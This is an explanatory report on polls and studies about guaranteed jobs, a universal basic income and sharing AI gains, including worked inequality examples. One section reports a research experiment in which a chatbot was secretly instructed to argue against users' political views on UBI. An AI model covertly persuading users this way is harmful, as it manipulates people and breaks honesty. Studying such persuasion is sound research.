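Workers who would quit their jobs may still want to work. In a separate question, workers imagined that they had lost their jobs and were receiving a basic income. Among those who value status most, 55% would look for paid work or start a business, which may help explain why they would leave their current jobs for so little money. So would 46% of those who value purpose or community. Of the workers driven by pay, 79% chose leisure, such as rest or travel, and Jacobs describes them as in effect retiring. But people could choose several activities, and 39% of this group also chose paid work or a business.

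### Polls that make people choose

The Collective Intelligence Project asked respondents in 64 countries to choose between two societies in which AI does most tasks. One guarantees everyone a job, with shorter hours and better conditions. The other guarantees everyone an income, and work is no longer central to life. Respondents preferred guaranteed jobs by 52% to 39%, and 9% had no preference (Perrigo, 2026, *People Want Jobs, Not UBI*). Jobs also led in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America, while North Americans were more evenly split, at 47% to 41%.

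People who chose jobs mostly wrote about purpose, identity and contact with others. Some feared that idleness would cause crime or drug use, but respondents disagreed much more about the argument about idleness. Three-quarters of Indonesians agreed that a guaranteed income would lead to laziness and corruption, compared with 10% of Buddhists, though both groups are small parts of the sample. People who chose the income wrote about freedom and security. One argued that people "can do meaningful things without having to work just to survive", and 62% agreed.

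Americans gave a more lopsided answer in a March 2026 Blue Rose Research poll that asked how the government should protect people from losing jobs to AI. Most (54%) chose creating good-paying jobs, while 17% chose giving people money directly, 15% wanted no intervention and 14% were unsure. Jobs led direct payments among both 2024 Kamala Harris voters (57% to 21%) and Trump voters (51% to 13%).

The same firm had earlier asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, by Bharat Ramamurti, a former economic adviser in the Biden White House, reports that even in that world, Americans preferred a job guarantee to a universal basic income. Young people and non-voters were the most attracted to a life spent pursuing their own interests, but fewer than 30% of either group saw it as a good thing. Middle-aged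 people were almost evenly split between the two policies, and people who had voted for both Biden and Harris leaned more towards a basic income.

Guaranteeing jobs is somewhat odd in a world where robots do almost everything. Unless people kept some tasks for themselves, many of the guaranteed jobs would be ones a robot could do for less. Respondents may have been expressing how much they value work in general, without thinking about what the jobs would involve.

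### What the choices leave out

Both polls with published percentages used wording that favours jobs. Blue Rose Research compared "good-paying jobs" with money for "basic needs", so anyone who wanted to keep a middle-class income had a reason to choose jobs, whatever they thought about work. The Collective Intelligence Project offered jobs with shorter hours and better conditions, which are better than the jobs many people have. Only 27% of its respondents said their current job met their own definition of a good one, although 67% thought it made a meaningful contribution to the world. Financially struggling people also preferred jobs, but those who disliked their current job as well were about evenly split.

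A job guarantee would have to specify the pay. *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (Main Street Independent, 2026) reports that Ayanna Pressley, a Democratic congresswoman, reintroduced a resolution in October 2026 for a federal guarantee of locally run jobs paying at least $25 an hour. For a 40-hour week that is $1,000, about four-fifths of what the median full-time American worker earns. A warehouse worker on $18 an hour would gain from switching, and his employer might have to raise wages to keep him. A programmer who had earned $130,000 a year would earn about $52,000 in a guaranteed job at that wage.

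People's answers might change with the job's hours, its distance from home, whether the manager could dismiss workers, and who pays for it. In a March 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% favoured a federal job guarantee funded by a tax increase on incomes above $200,000, and 75% favoured one funded by a tax increase only on incomes above $1 million (Verasight, *A jobs guarantee funded by high-income taxes has broad support*, 2026).

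People can also want both policies. Lehner (2026), in *What Do Unemployed Workers Want*, asked unemployed people in Austria about guaranteed jobs and a guaranteed income, randomly varying how generous each policy was. Majorities supported both, with somewhat more support for jobs. More generous versions of either policy were more popular. Respondents were much more willing to take a guaranteed job if it paid more than the average unemployment benefit.

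Some people may also prefer jobs because they doubt the income would arrive. Gina Neff, who runs a centre for technology and democracy at the University of Cambridge, told Perrigo that people have more confidence in getting ahead through work than in the AI economy giving them a stable income. Someone who thinks this way might choose a job for the security, but would choose the income if she trusted whoever was paying it.

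Open-ended questions produce a wider range of answers. In Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026), nearly 1,000 registered voters wrote about how people should earn a living and find a purpose if AI keeps doing more of the work. Many suggested caring for others or learning a skilled trade, and some questioned whether people should have to earn their income at all.

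### Does losing the work hurt more than losing the money?

Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published the classic study of unemployment in 1933. They studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where most residents lost their jobs when the only factory closed during the Great Depression. One woman told them that she longed to go back to the factory, and "not only for the money". Jahoda later concluded that work meets needs people have even when they are not short of money, including a structure for the day, contact with others, a shared purpose, recognition and activity.

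The villagers lost their wages and their work at the same time, so we can't tell from their experience which loss hurt more. An experiment can separate the two by paying some people to work and giving others the same money without work. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) describes such an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where refugees may not legally take jobs. One group worked about two and a half hours a day, three days a week, walking around their part of the camp and recording what their neighbours were doing. A second group received the same pay without the work, and a control group received only a small fee for answering surveys.

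After two months, the workers scored 0.21 points higher than the control group on an index of wellbeing that covers depression, stress, life satisfaction and self-worth. Cash alone raised the score by 0.06, too little to distinguish from chance. When Hussam and colleagues offered the workers another week without pay, 69% were willing to work it. Most of them would rather do so than receive about $2.50, as much as the average participant had in savings, for an easier activity.

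For these refugees, a small amount of work improved wellbeing more than the money did. They had been spending about eight hours a day napping or sitting idle, so their situation was very different from that of a salaried worker with a mortgage. The cash also did not replace a full salary, so the experiment did not measure how much a family would suffer from losing one. But the result fits with what workers in richer countries say. If seven or eight hours of work a week can provide much of what people value about a job, a full-time worker may be glad to give up the other thirty and still miss work if it disappeared altogether.

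Part of the harm of unemployment also comes from what other people think. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they retired. They still had no job, but people don't expect pensioners to work. If AI made it normal not to work, people without jobs might feel less ashamed. But that would not give them colleagues or something to do, and the refugees benefited from work even though hardly anyone around them had a job.

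### The case for freedom from work

In the Economics for Inclusive Prosperity policy brief *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), the economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner set out the argument for unconditional cash. If people choose what is best for them, adding a work requirement to a benefit can make recipients worse off but not better off. Those who want to work can do so without the requirement, so it affects only people who would rather do something else, such as look after a sick parent. In Jacobs's survey, 57% of purpose-driven workers said they would volunteer or care for others if they lost their job and had a basic income.

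A guaranteed income also helps people who stay in work. A cleaner whose manager bullies her can leave if she has an income to fall back on, and he may treat her better because he knows she could quit. Benefits that depend on having a job weaken her position, because she would lose them along with her wages. A job guarantee gives her a similar way out if the guaranteed job is bearable.

The argument depends on there being jobs for people who want them. If AI had taken most of the paid work, people with a basic income would be free to do many things but might not be able to get a job. The argument also treats each person's choice separately, although part of what a job provides depends on other people coming to work. One person who quits can still meet old colleagues for lunch, but if the whole office closes, the colleagues may drift apart.

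Money can give people a sense of purpose too. In a German experiment that paid people €1,200 a month for three years, recipients reported greater purpose in life and better mental health, and part of the gain lasted after the payments ended. Most of them kept the work they had, so the trial is better evidence of how cash affects people with jobs than of how it affects people who have lost them.

Economics for Inclusive Prosperity presents basic income and guaranteed jobs as complements, with the income as a floor for everyone and the jobs for people who lack structure and recognition, especially the long-term unemployed. Having both would cost more than either policy alone, but people would not have to choose between a secure income and something to do.

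### What a job guarantee did in Marienthal

Austria's public employment service ran a job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, from October 2020 to March 2024. It offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for nine months or more. After about eight weeks of preparation, some people took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers. Most joined a new social enterprise that did work such as childcare, gardening, carpentry and renovation. They earned at least the minimum in Austria's collective wage agreements, around €1,500 a month in 2020, which was less than half the local average. People could decline without losing their unemployment benefits, but everyone who was offered a job after the preparation took it.

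Werner V., aged 60, had made more than 600 job applications in three years. Employers considered him "too old, too expensive, over-qualified", he says in *Helping long-term unemployed people back into work*, published by UKRI, the United Kingdom's research funding agency.

Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, paired similar people among the first 62 participants and randomly chose one from each pair to start four months earlier. In February 2021, those already working received €1,280 a month on average, and those still waiting received €888. Those working also scored higher on a scale of the benefits Jahoda described (0.68 against 0.57, out of 1) and felt more active and more recognised. The two groups did not clearly differ in depression, anxiety or sense of social status. Only about 43 people answered these questions, so the experiment could have missed moderate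 effects.

Over the three and a half years, participants were employed for 771 days on average, compared with 216 for similar unemployed people in nearby towns. Subsidised jobs account for about 93% of the difference. The programme mostly worked by employing people while it lasted, although participants also spent slightly more time in unsubsidised jobs and self-employment.

A job guarantee could harm other workers, such as private gardeners who lost customers to the town's new ones. People might also stop looking for work while they waited to qualify. Kasy and Lehner found no sign of either effect when they compared Gramatneusiedl with a weighted average of similar towns. Short-term unemployment did not clearly rise, and people who had recently lost their jobs found new ones faster than in the other towns. Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points, more than in any of the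 25 comparison towns. Total unemployment fell by about one point, but roughly three in ten of the comparison towns did at least as well, so that fall may be due to chance. One small programme is also unlikely to show how a national one would affect private employers.

The journal version, *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), estimates that the programme cost €237 per participant per month and raised participants' income by €102. In the 2025 draft, extra income had matched extra cost over roughly the first two years. By the newer figures, giving participants the money directly would have raised their incomes more, so the case for the programme depends on what they gained from the work besides income, and on any benefit to the town.

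The Gramatneusiedl program offered work to a few dozen people whom employers had passed over while other jobs existed. After mass displacement by AI, a guarantee would have to find useful work for millions, including accountants and programmers used to much higher pay. If robots could also repair furniture and tend gardens more cheaply than people, the main reason to pay people for these jobs would be to give them work. Some workers would probably find that humiliating. But Hussam and colleagues found little evidence that the refugees benefited because their task was useful. The clearest change was that the workers felt more valuable to their families.

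## Which ways of sharing AI gains do people support?

When pollsters ask about ways of sharing AI gains one at a time, most Americans support most of them, particularly if AI companies would pay. Help with finding or keeping work tends to be more popular than cash. Support for a universal basic income has ranged from 43% to 62% in national polls, and much of that variation is probably due to question wording.

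### Support for a basic income depends on the question

In autumn 2017, five years before ChatGPT appeared, Gallup and Northeastern University asked 3,297 American adults about a UBI for workers who lose their jobs because of AI. Forty-eight percent supported it and 52% opposed it. When they asked again in spring 2019, support was 43% in the United States, 77% in the United Kingdom and 75% in Canada. Gallup suggests that Britons and Canadians may be more supportive because they are used to a stronger safety net.

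Despite its name, the 2017 plan was not universal, because only displaced workers would have received the money. The 2019 question described a yearly payment to every adult, but added that it would support people who lose their jobs to AI. People with secure jobs could have thought they would receive the payment or only help pay for it. In summer 2020 the Pew Research Center asked a clearer question, about $1,000 a month from the federal government for every adult citizen, whether or not they work. Forty-five percent of Americans were in favour and 54% against.

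Two advocacy groups with opposite politics have since found more support by asking about a UBI funded by technology companies. In The Western Journal's *AI-Driven Job Loss Is Coming*, two staff members of the Heartland Institute, a conservative group that opposes UBI, report that 62% of voters supported the idea in a poll it ran with Rasmussen Reports, apparently in 2025. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, reported 59% in July 2026.

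| Poll (United States) | Who would receive the money | Who would pay | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2017, adults | Workers displaced by AI | Not named | 48% |
| Gallup, 2019, adults | Every adult, as support for people displaced by AI | Not named | 43% |
| Pew, 2020, adults | Every adult citizen | Not named | 45% |
| The Western Journal (Heartland and Rasmussen), about 2025, voters | Every American | Technology companies | 62% |
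| Data for Progress, 2026, voters | Everyone | AI companies | 59% |

Limiting the payment to displaced workers seems to make little difference to support, since the first three figures are within five points of each other. Support is 11 to 19 points higher in the two polls that mention a company tax. Those polls are also more recent and surveyed voters instead of all adults, so it's impossible to tell from them how much of the gap comes from the tax. The tax probably accounts for some of it, because in the Verasight poll on a job guarantee described earlier, support was ten points higher when the tax increase applied only to incomes above $1 million instead of $200,000.

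The company tax may also appeal to people who usually oppose government payments. In 2017, only 28% of Republicans supported the plan, compared with 65% of Democrats. In the Heartland poll, 60% of people who called themselves conservative supported a UBI and only 16% strongly opposed it. Heartland calls UBI "a dangerous form of collectivism", so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate support, although a high figure helps it to warn its readers.

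The size of the payment also matters, and most of these questions left it out. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026 and found that they would support a UBI or a job guarantee if AI caused some of the widespread problems they fear. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), the magazine's editor, Jerusalem Demsas, points out that support depends on whether people picture $15,000 or $50,000 each. Someone who wants a $15,000 income floor for everyone might reject a $50,000 payment as too expensive, while a programmer who expects to lose a large salary might see $15,000 as no help.

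### Who should pay

Gallup also asked supporters of a UBI whether they would pay higher taxes themselves to fund it. The last row of the table is the product of the first two rows, the share of all adults who both supported a UBI and would pay higher taxes for it.

| | US, 2017 | US, 2019 | UK, 2019 | Canada, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who support the plan | 48% | 43% | 77% | 75% |
| Supporters who would pay more tax | 46% | 75% | 53% | 49% |
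| Adults who support it and would pay more tax | 22% | 32% | 41% | 37% |

In 2019 Britons were 34 points more likely than Americans to support the plan, but only about nine points more likely to support it and accept a higher tax bill. So much of the extra support in Britain and Canada came from people who wanted others to pay. Two-thirds of supporters in Britain and in Canada, and three-quarters in the United States, agreed that the companies that benefit most from AI should pay more tax.

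Americans prefer taxing AI companies to taxing the very wealthy. In March 2026 Blue Rose Research asked how the government should fund a programme to protect workers from losing jobs to AI. Forty-nine percent chose a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, 27% chose a tax on the wealth of people with more than $50 million, and 25% weren't sure. The company tax was about as popular among Trump voters (50%) as among Harris voters (47%), but the wealth tax was much less popular among Trump voters (20%) than among Harris voters (33%). Both taxes would fall largely on rich people, since they own most company shares. Perhaps conservatives prefer the company tax because they think a wealth tax punishes success, while AI companies should pay for the damage they cause.

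A company can also pass on part of a tax through higher prices, lower pay or smaller returns for pension savers. Support would probably be lower if the survey question mentioned this.

### Cash compared with other kinds of help

Among uses for the proposed tax on AI companies in the Data for Progress poll, training for displaced workers and a job creation programme each had 74% support, expanded unemployment insurance had 70%, and a UBI had 59%. The basic income campaigner Scott Santens pointed out in a reply that only the UBI would also pay people who keep their jobs. He saw this as an advantage because AI could lower their pay. Voters who think of the money as help for people who have lost something may see paying people who still have jobs as waste.

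Fortune (2026) reports that workers in a May 2026 survey by the Milken Institute, a think tank, and the Harris Poll also wanted support through the transition more than a cheque to sit it out. They supported proposals including wage insurance, which pays displaced workers part of the difference when they take a lower-paid job. Unlike a UBI, it pays only people who go back to work. If a bookkeeper on $60,000 could find only a $45,000 job, a scheme that covered half the gap would pay her $7,500 a year.

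The Washington Examiner's *Americans Still Believe in Work. The AI Crowd Hasn’t Gotten the Memo* (2026), an opinion article that the conservative American Enterprise Institute republished, cites polls in which Americans overwhelmingly say that able-bodied adults should work or look for work to receive welfare. Many of the same people must also support a UBI when a pollster describes it as a tax on technology companies. These views conflict because a UBI has no work requirement, but someone answering a short question may not think about that.

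Cash does better as a dividend. In June 2026 the polling company Verasight gave 1,000 American adults a list of policy ideas on AI and asked them to tick all those they wanted. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports these results:

| Policy idea | Ticked by |
|---|---|
| Tax AI companies and data centres and pay all Americans an AI dividend | 39.9% |
| Free retraining for all workers | 37.3% |
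| Easier access to unemployment benefits | 36.3% |
| End tax breaks for data centres | 35.9% |
| Make student loan repayments depend on having a job and on income | 24.5% |
| Ban the use of AI | 17.7% |
| Do nothing | 8.7% |

The top four options are too close to rank with a sample of this size. A universal cash payment did as well as retraining here but trailed it by 15 points in the Data for Progress poll. People may take a "dividend" to mean a modest share of the profits and "universal basic income" to mean living without work. The dividend option also began with a tax on AI companies and data centres, so some people may have chosen it because of the tax.

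No idea on the list got a majority, but this doesn't mean that most Americans oppose them all. People tend to skip ideas on a list that they would accept if asked directly, since ticking a box takes more effort than saying yes. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* reports that when another Verasight survey asked 1,690 adults a direct question, 69% supported making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public wealth fund. This is the central idea of a bill by Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and is far more drastic than a dividend tax.

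Americans also favour shared ownership when they imagine a more distant future with almost no paid work. Ramamurti reports that the most common answer in the Blue Rose Research survey about such a world was that every citizen should own an equal share of the machines. Even more respondents wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. Trump voters were somewhat more likely than Democrats to support private ownership, but they too preferred broad sharing.

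Outside the United States, support for cash depended on the question. The Collective Intelligence Project asked people in 64 countries what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs. Fifty-seven percent chose free public services such as health care and housing, and 10% chose cash. But when it asked how a global AI fund should distribute its resources, 67% chose direct cash payments to people, and 9% chose government grants or better public services. The project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. People may also find it easier to imagine a global fund sending them money than running their local hospital.

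### Testing 79 policies with arguments for and against

Support for a policy in an ordinary poll can be misleading because respondents often haven't heard the case against it. To try to correct for this, the Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP), which develops economic policies for an AI economy, worked with Blue Rose Research to test 79 policies on 56,000 Americans. Respondents read very short arguments for and against a policy, then had to say whether they supported or opposed it, with no undecided option.

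CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports net support, the percentage in favour minus the percentage against. Respondents had to choose a side, so a score of +40 means 70% were in favour and 30% against. Twelve of the 79 policies scored at least +40, 48 scored at least +15, and 61 scored above zero.

Labour market and training policies had significantly more support than policies on taxes, income support, and ownership. CSAIP found strong support for retraining, compensating workers affected by automation, and strengthening the existing safety net. It also found significant support for moving money from companies and the wealthiest to workers, and for making AI companies responsible for the disruption they cause. Respondents were least familiar with taxes and ownership plans, which may partly explain the lower support for them.

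Mentioning AI does not seem to make a policy more popular. Of the 48 policies that mentioned AI, 31 had majority support, compared with 30 of the 31 that did not. CSAIP included these general economic policies for comparison and may have picked familiar ones, so the difference doesn't prove that mentioning AI reduces support. But politicians can't assume that people will accept a new tax or fund just because it is a response to AI.

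The forced choice can raise or lower a policy's net score. Suppose 45% support a policy, 30% oppose it and 25% are unsure, for a net score of +15. If the unsure people split evenly, the score stays at +15. If they all choose no, it falls to −10. The exact order of the list is also uncertain. If each person judged only one policy, about 700 people judged each, which is enough to distinguish +40 from +15 but not scores a few points apart.

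CSAIP has a political aim, and its founders include David Shor of Blue Rose Research and veterans of the Obama and Biden administrations. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours faster adoption of technology, calls Blue Rose Research's March poll a Democratic messaging document. The CSAIP test is fairer than that poll because respondents read both sides, but a hostile advertising campaign would use longer and sharper arguments than the test's single sentence. CSAIP warns that the most popular policies may not be the most effective, and that some policies large enough for the problem may be hard to win support for.

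### Why people think the gains should be shared

People who agree that AI companies should share their gains have different reasons. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked respondents to choose among several, 46% said that AI is built on shared human knowledge, 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs, and 13% said companies had trained AI on people's personal data without consent. Shared knowledge was the most common answer in every income group, but compensation for lost jobs narrowly led in Europe, by 41% to 39%, and half of respondents in the Middle East and North Africa chose it.

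The reason for sharing AI gains suggests who should be paid and for how long. If the aim is to compensate people for lost work, a translator who loses her clients to AI has a claim until she finds new work, but a plumber with plenty of work has none. If the reason is that AI is a product of everything people have written and discovered, both have a claim for as long as the companies profit. The Collective Intelligence Project therefore associates compensation with temporary safety nets and shared knowledge with a permanent return for everyone.

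Politicians often give both reasons. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress as a Democrat in 2026, calls direct payments an "insurance policy" against disruption and says that AI wealth comes from "our data, our ideas, our work", according to Semafor. Giving both reasons may win more supporters, but it does not settle whether people who never lose work should also be paid.

Shared knowledge seems to persuade people that companies owe the public something, but not that everyone should receive the same amount. If budgets were limited, 55% of respondents would rather give more money to fewer people in real need than spread it thinly. With $1 million for a town of 1,000 people, for example, a UBI would give everyone $1,000, while these respondents would rather give something like $5,000 each to the 200 poorest. Sixty-four percent would start with the poorest regions, even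 if AI did not cause their poverty.

### What happened when people voted

Voters in Switzerland and Hamburg have rejected basic income proposals. In June 2016 about 77% of Swiss voters opposed a constitutional amendment that would have introduced an unconditional basic income. The amendment set no amount, but campaigners had suggested 2,500 francs a month for adults. The government warned that the scheme would require large tax increases or spending cuts. In October 2025 about 63% of Hamburg voters opposed a much smaller proposal, a publicly funded trial with around 2,000 residents.

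These votes can't be compared directly with the Gallup and American advocacy polls, which asked different people about different plans. Polls shortly before the Swiss vote also pointed to a clear defeat, so polling can work when people are considering a specific proposal and have heard the arguments. General questions are less reliable, partly because saying yes to them has no consequences. Someone who is unsure may also agree with a pollster just to be obliging, but can vote no in a referendum to keep things as they are.

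A referendum campaign also gives opponents months to raise doubts about cost, idleness and migration. A UBI would therefore need support that lasts after people have heard those doubts, and an experiment on AI chatbots gives some idea of how much might last.

### How firm these views are

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's politics without their noticing. They chose UBI as the topic partly because most Americans hear little about it from politicians and few are likely to have settled views. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to a specially built chatbot. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks.

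One group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of UBI whenever the subject came up naturally, such as in a conversation about household finances. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, but at the end one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. One open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. Velez and colleagues also treated a question about a UBI of $1,500 a month as a hypothetical ballot, counting neutral answers as votes against. The hidden arguments changed the vote by about one percentage point, which could be due to chance, while the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

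The hidden arguments did little mainly because people rarely saw them. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned UBI to only a third of the group. Even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, the share reached only 60%. Most people's views on UBI may therefore be stable in daily life because the subject seldom comes up.

In the open conversation, people who had supported UBI changed their views more than people who had opposed it (0.42 versus 0.22 standard deviations). Velez and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, so it is less certain than the main result. If it holds, support for a UBI is easier to change than opposition to it, which would fit what happened in Switzerland and Hamburg.

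A real campaign would probably move people less than 21 points, because voters would hear both sides and many would avoid the argument. People also answered right after the conversation, before the effect could fade. In a side experiment on attitudes to social media, the chatbot's influence fell from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations within three weeks. But even a third of the 21-point effect would turn the 59% in the Data for Progress poll into a close vote.

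Earlier polls also suggest that Americans' opinions were unsettled. In 2017 Gallup respondents without a bachelor's degree were more favourable to a UBI than graduates, by 51% to 42%. Two years later 54% of people with a bachelor's degree supported it, against 38% of those with no more than a high school education. Gallup had switched from postal to online questionnaires and changed the wording, but this should not have reversed the pattern if opinions were settled. More recently, an analysis of a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that people who are anxious about automation are more supportive of a UBI or a robot tax, and that this anxiety is shared across levels of education (IFOW's *AI, the Future of Work, and the Politics of the Welfare State*).

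Few voters have had much reason to think through how AI gains should be shared. In The Argument's poll, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay, points out that Democrats and Republicans agree on broad questions about regulating AI but diverge on more specific ones. If one party adopted a UBI or a public wealth fund, many supporters of the other party would probably turn against the policy.

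Job losses could push opinion the other way. Free Systems predicts a backlash if unemployment rises by two percentage points and people blame AI. Voters might then want measures that go well beyond a dividend or a wealth fund, such as bans on AI in some industries, a right for workers to refuse automation, and much heavier taxes on AI companies. Free Systems describes the two-point threshold as a guess, and no country has yet voted on sharing AI gains while large numbers of its people were losing work to AI.

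## Would a universal basic income reduce inequality?

A universal basic income would reduce inequality if richer people paid for most of it through higher taxes. If a government paid for it by abolishing benefits that now go mainly to poor people, inequality could stay about the same or even increase.

### Five people and a flat tax

Suppose a country has five residents, who earn nothing, $20,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $180,000 a year. The government taxes all earnings at 20%, which raises $60,000, and divides the money equally, so everyone receives $12,000.

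| Earnings | Tax | Payment | Final income | Net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | +$12,000 |
| $20,000 | $4,000 | $12,000 | $28,000 | +$8,000 |
| $40,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 | $44,000 | +$4,000 |
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| $180,000 | $36,000 | $12,000 | $156,000 | −$24,000 |

The Gini coefficient drops from 0.53 to 0.43. The payment alone would leave the richest person $180,000 ahead of the poorest, because it adds the same amount to every income. The tax cuts that gap to $144,000. For this reason, Growiec and colleagues treat how a government finances a UBI as the key question for inequality.

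The plan's gross cost is $60,000, a fifth of the country's total income, but much of that money goes back to the people who paid it. The person on $60,000, for example, pays $12,000 and receives $12,000. The net transfer, which measures how much the plan redistributes, is the money that ends up with somebody else. It is only $24,000, all of it from the richest person. The gross cost still matters because it sets the tax rate, and therefore how much people keep of each extra dollar they earn.

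The headline figures for real plans are usually gross costs. The Niskanen Center's *Less-than-Universal Basic Income* puts the cost of $1,000 a month for all 330 million US residents at almost $4 trillion a year, more than half of the 2024 federal budget.

The government could produce the same final incomes with a negative income tax. It would pay $12,000 to anyone with no earnings and reduce the payment by 20 cents for each dollar earned, so that it reached zero at $60,000. People would pay 20% tax on earnings above $60,000. The person on $20,000 would receive $8,000, and the person on $180,000 would pay 20% of $120,000, which is $24,000. Hoynes and Rothstein (2019), in *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries*, note that a UBI with a flat tax is equivalent in accounting terms to a negative income tax. However, the government's budget would show $60,000 for the UBI and $24,000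 for the negative income tax.

A UBI and a negative income tax could feel quite different in practice. A UBI arrives every month whatever happens, while a negative income tax requires an office to track what each person earns. Hoynes and Rothstein also suggest that keeping the payment separate from the tax may win more support, because even high earners would see money coming in.

### What the payment replaces

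Unlike the five residents, people in rich countries have benefits to lose. Suppose the residents' country already pays $20,000 to anyone without earnings and reduces this by 50 cents for each dollar earned. The person earning $20,000 then receives $10,000, and people earning $40,000 or more receive nothing. A 10% tax on earnings covers the $30,000 cost. A new government keeps the tax but shares the $30,000 equally, so everyone gets $6,000. The last column shows the original $12,000 plan, again with no other benefits.

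| Earnings | Final income with the low-income benefit, 10% tax | Final income with a $6,000 UBI, 10% tax | Final income with a $12,000 UBI, 20% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $20,000 | $28,000 | $24,000 | $28,000 |
| $40,000 | $36,000 | $42,000 | $44,000 |
| $60,000 | $54,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| $180,000 | $162,000 | $168,000 | $156,000 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

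Replacing the old benefit with the $6,000 UBI costs the poorest person $14,000 and gives the richest an extra $6,000. Doubling the tax to fund a $12,000 UBI brings inequality back almost to where it was, but the poorest person is still $8,000 worse off. However, the old benefit rewards work less. If the person with no earnings takes a job paying $20,000, his income rises by only $8,000 under the old benefit, because he loses $10,000 in benefits and pays $2,000 in tax. With the $12,000 UBI, it would rise by $16,000.

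The OECD's *Basic Income as a Policy Option* (2017) examined a swap like this for Finland, France, Italy and the United Kingdom. Browne and Immervoll (2018) give the details in *Mechanics of replacing benefit systems with a basic income*. Their computer model applies each country's 2015 tax and benefit rules to a representative sample of households. In the simulation, everyone below pension age receives a flat payment, with a different rate for children. It replaces unemployment benefits, social assistance, family benefits, student grants and early-retirement pensions. Housing benefits stay, and disabled people keep any higher amount they already receive. The government taxes the payment and abolishes tax-free allowances, so people pay income tax from the first euro or pound. Browne and Immervoll set the payment at the level that would leave each government's budget unchanged.

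| | Finland | France | Italy | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment per adult, after tax | €527 | €456 | €158 | £230 |
| Payment as a share of the poverty line | 49% | 50% | 21% | 33% |
| Gini coefficient, before → after | 0.241 → 0.243 | 0.283 → 0.278 | 0.325 → 0.322 | 0.320 → 0.318 |
| People in poverty, before → after | 7% → 8% | 6% → 9% | 13% → 13% | 10% → 15% |

Inequality, as measured by the Gini coefficient, would hardly change in any of the four countries, but poverty would rise in three of them. Most households would gain or lose substantially. Early retirees would often lose a lot because their pensions are much larger than the payment, and lone parents on low incomes would lose the extra help they now get. Middle-income couples who earn too much for benefits would usually gain. The Gini coefficient covers the whole range of incomes, so gains in the middle can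 offset losses among the poor.

Even payments this small would need much higher taxes. Tax revenue would have to rise by 10.2% of national output in Finland, 6.1% in the United Kingdom, 5.6% in France and 2% in Italy. To pay as much as its existing safety net does, the United Kingdom would also have to raise every income tax rate by a quarter.

The simulations assume that nobody changes how much they work, and they cover only one kind of UBI, which replaces most other benefits and costs the government nothing extra. Browne and Immervoll accept that a smaller payment on top of existing benefits could make sense if the aim were to share the gains from technology more widely.

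American proposals for a universal basic income differ widely in which benefits they would replace. Kearney and Mogstad (2019) describe several in *Universal Basic Income (UBI) as a Policy Response to Current Challenges*. Charles Murray, a conservative political scientist, would abolish Social Security (the public pension), Medicare and Medicaid (public health insurance for older and poorer people), and most other transfers. Adults over 20 would instead get $13,000 a year, reduced for people with higher incomes, and would have to spend $3,000 of it on health insurance. Andrew Yang, who ran for president in 2020, would let people choose between their current benefits and $1,000 a month, partly funded by a value-added tax. This protects people from losing benefits, but someone whose benefits are already worth $1,000 a month would gain nothing and still pay the new tax on purchases.

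Hoynes and Rothstein calculated how much different American households received in government transfers in 2016, leaving out health insurance. Adjusted for household size, transfers came to $12,600 per person in households with someone aged 62 or over, $8,000 in households with a disabled member, $2,200 in other families with children and $500 in all other households. Dividing the same money equally would move it from old and disabled people to younger people without children, and from low earners to higher earners. A UBI of $12,000 a year for every adult would cost about $3 trillion a year. If the government kept Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid, the money from the remaining programmes would cover only about a fifth of that. Hoynes and Rothstein expect a large reduction in inequality only if the UBI comes on top of existing help and a progressive tax pays for it.

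### The case for paying everyone

Benefits for the poor often fail to reach the people they are meant for. Hoynes and Rothstein report that only about half of eligible families claimed the main American cash welfare programme before it was abolished in 1996, partly because of stigma. Browne and Immervoll find that in about half of OECD countries, fewer than half of active jobseekers receive unemployment support. The typical American household without children, older people or disabled members got less than $250 per person a year in transfers, even if nobody had earnings. A payment to everyone would reach nearly all of these people, and receiving it would not mark anyone out as poor.

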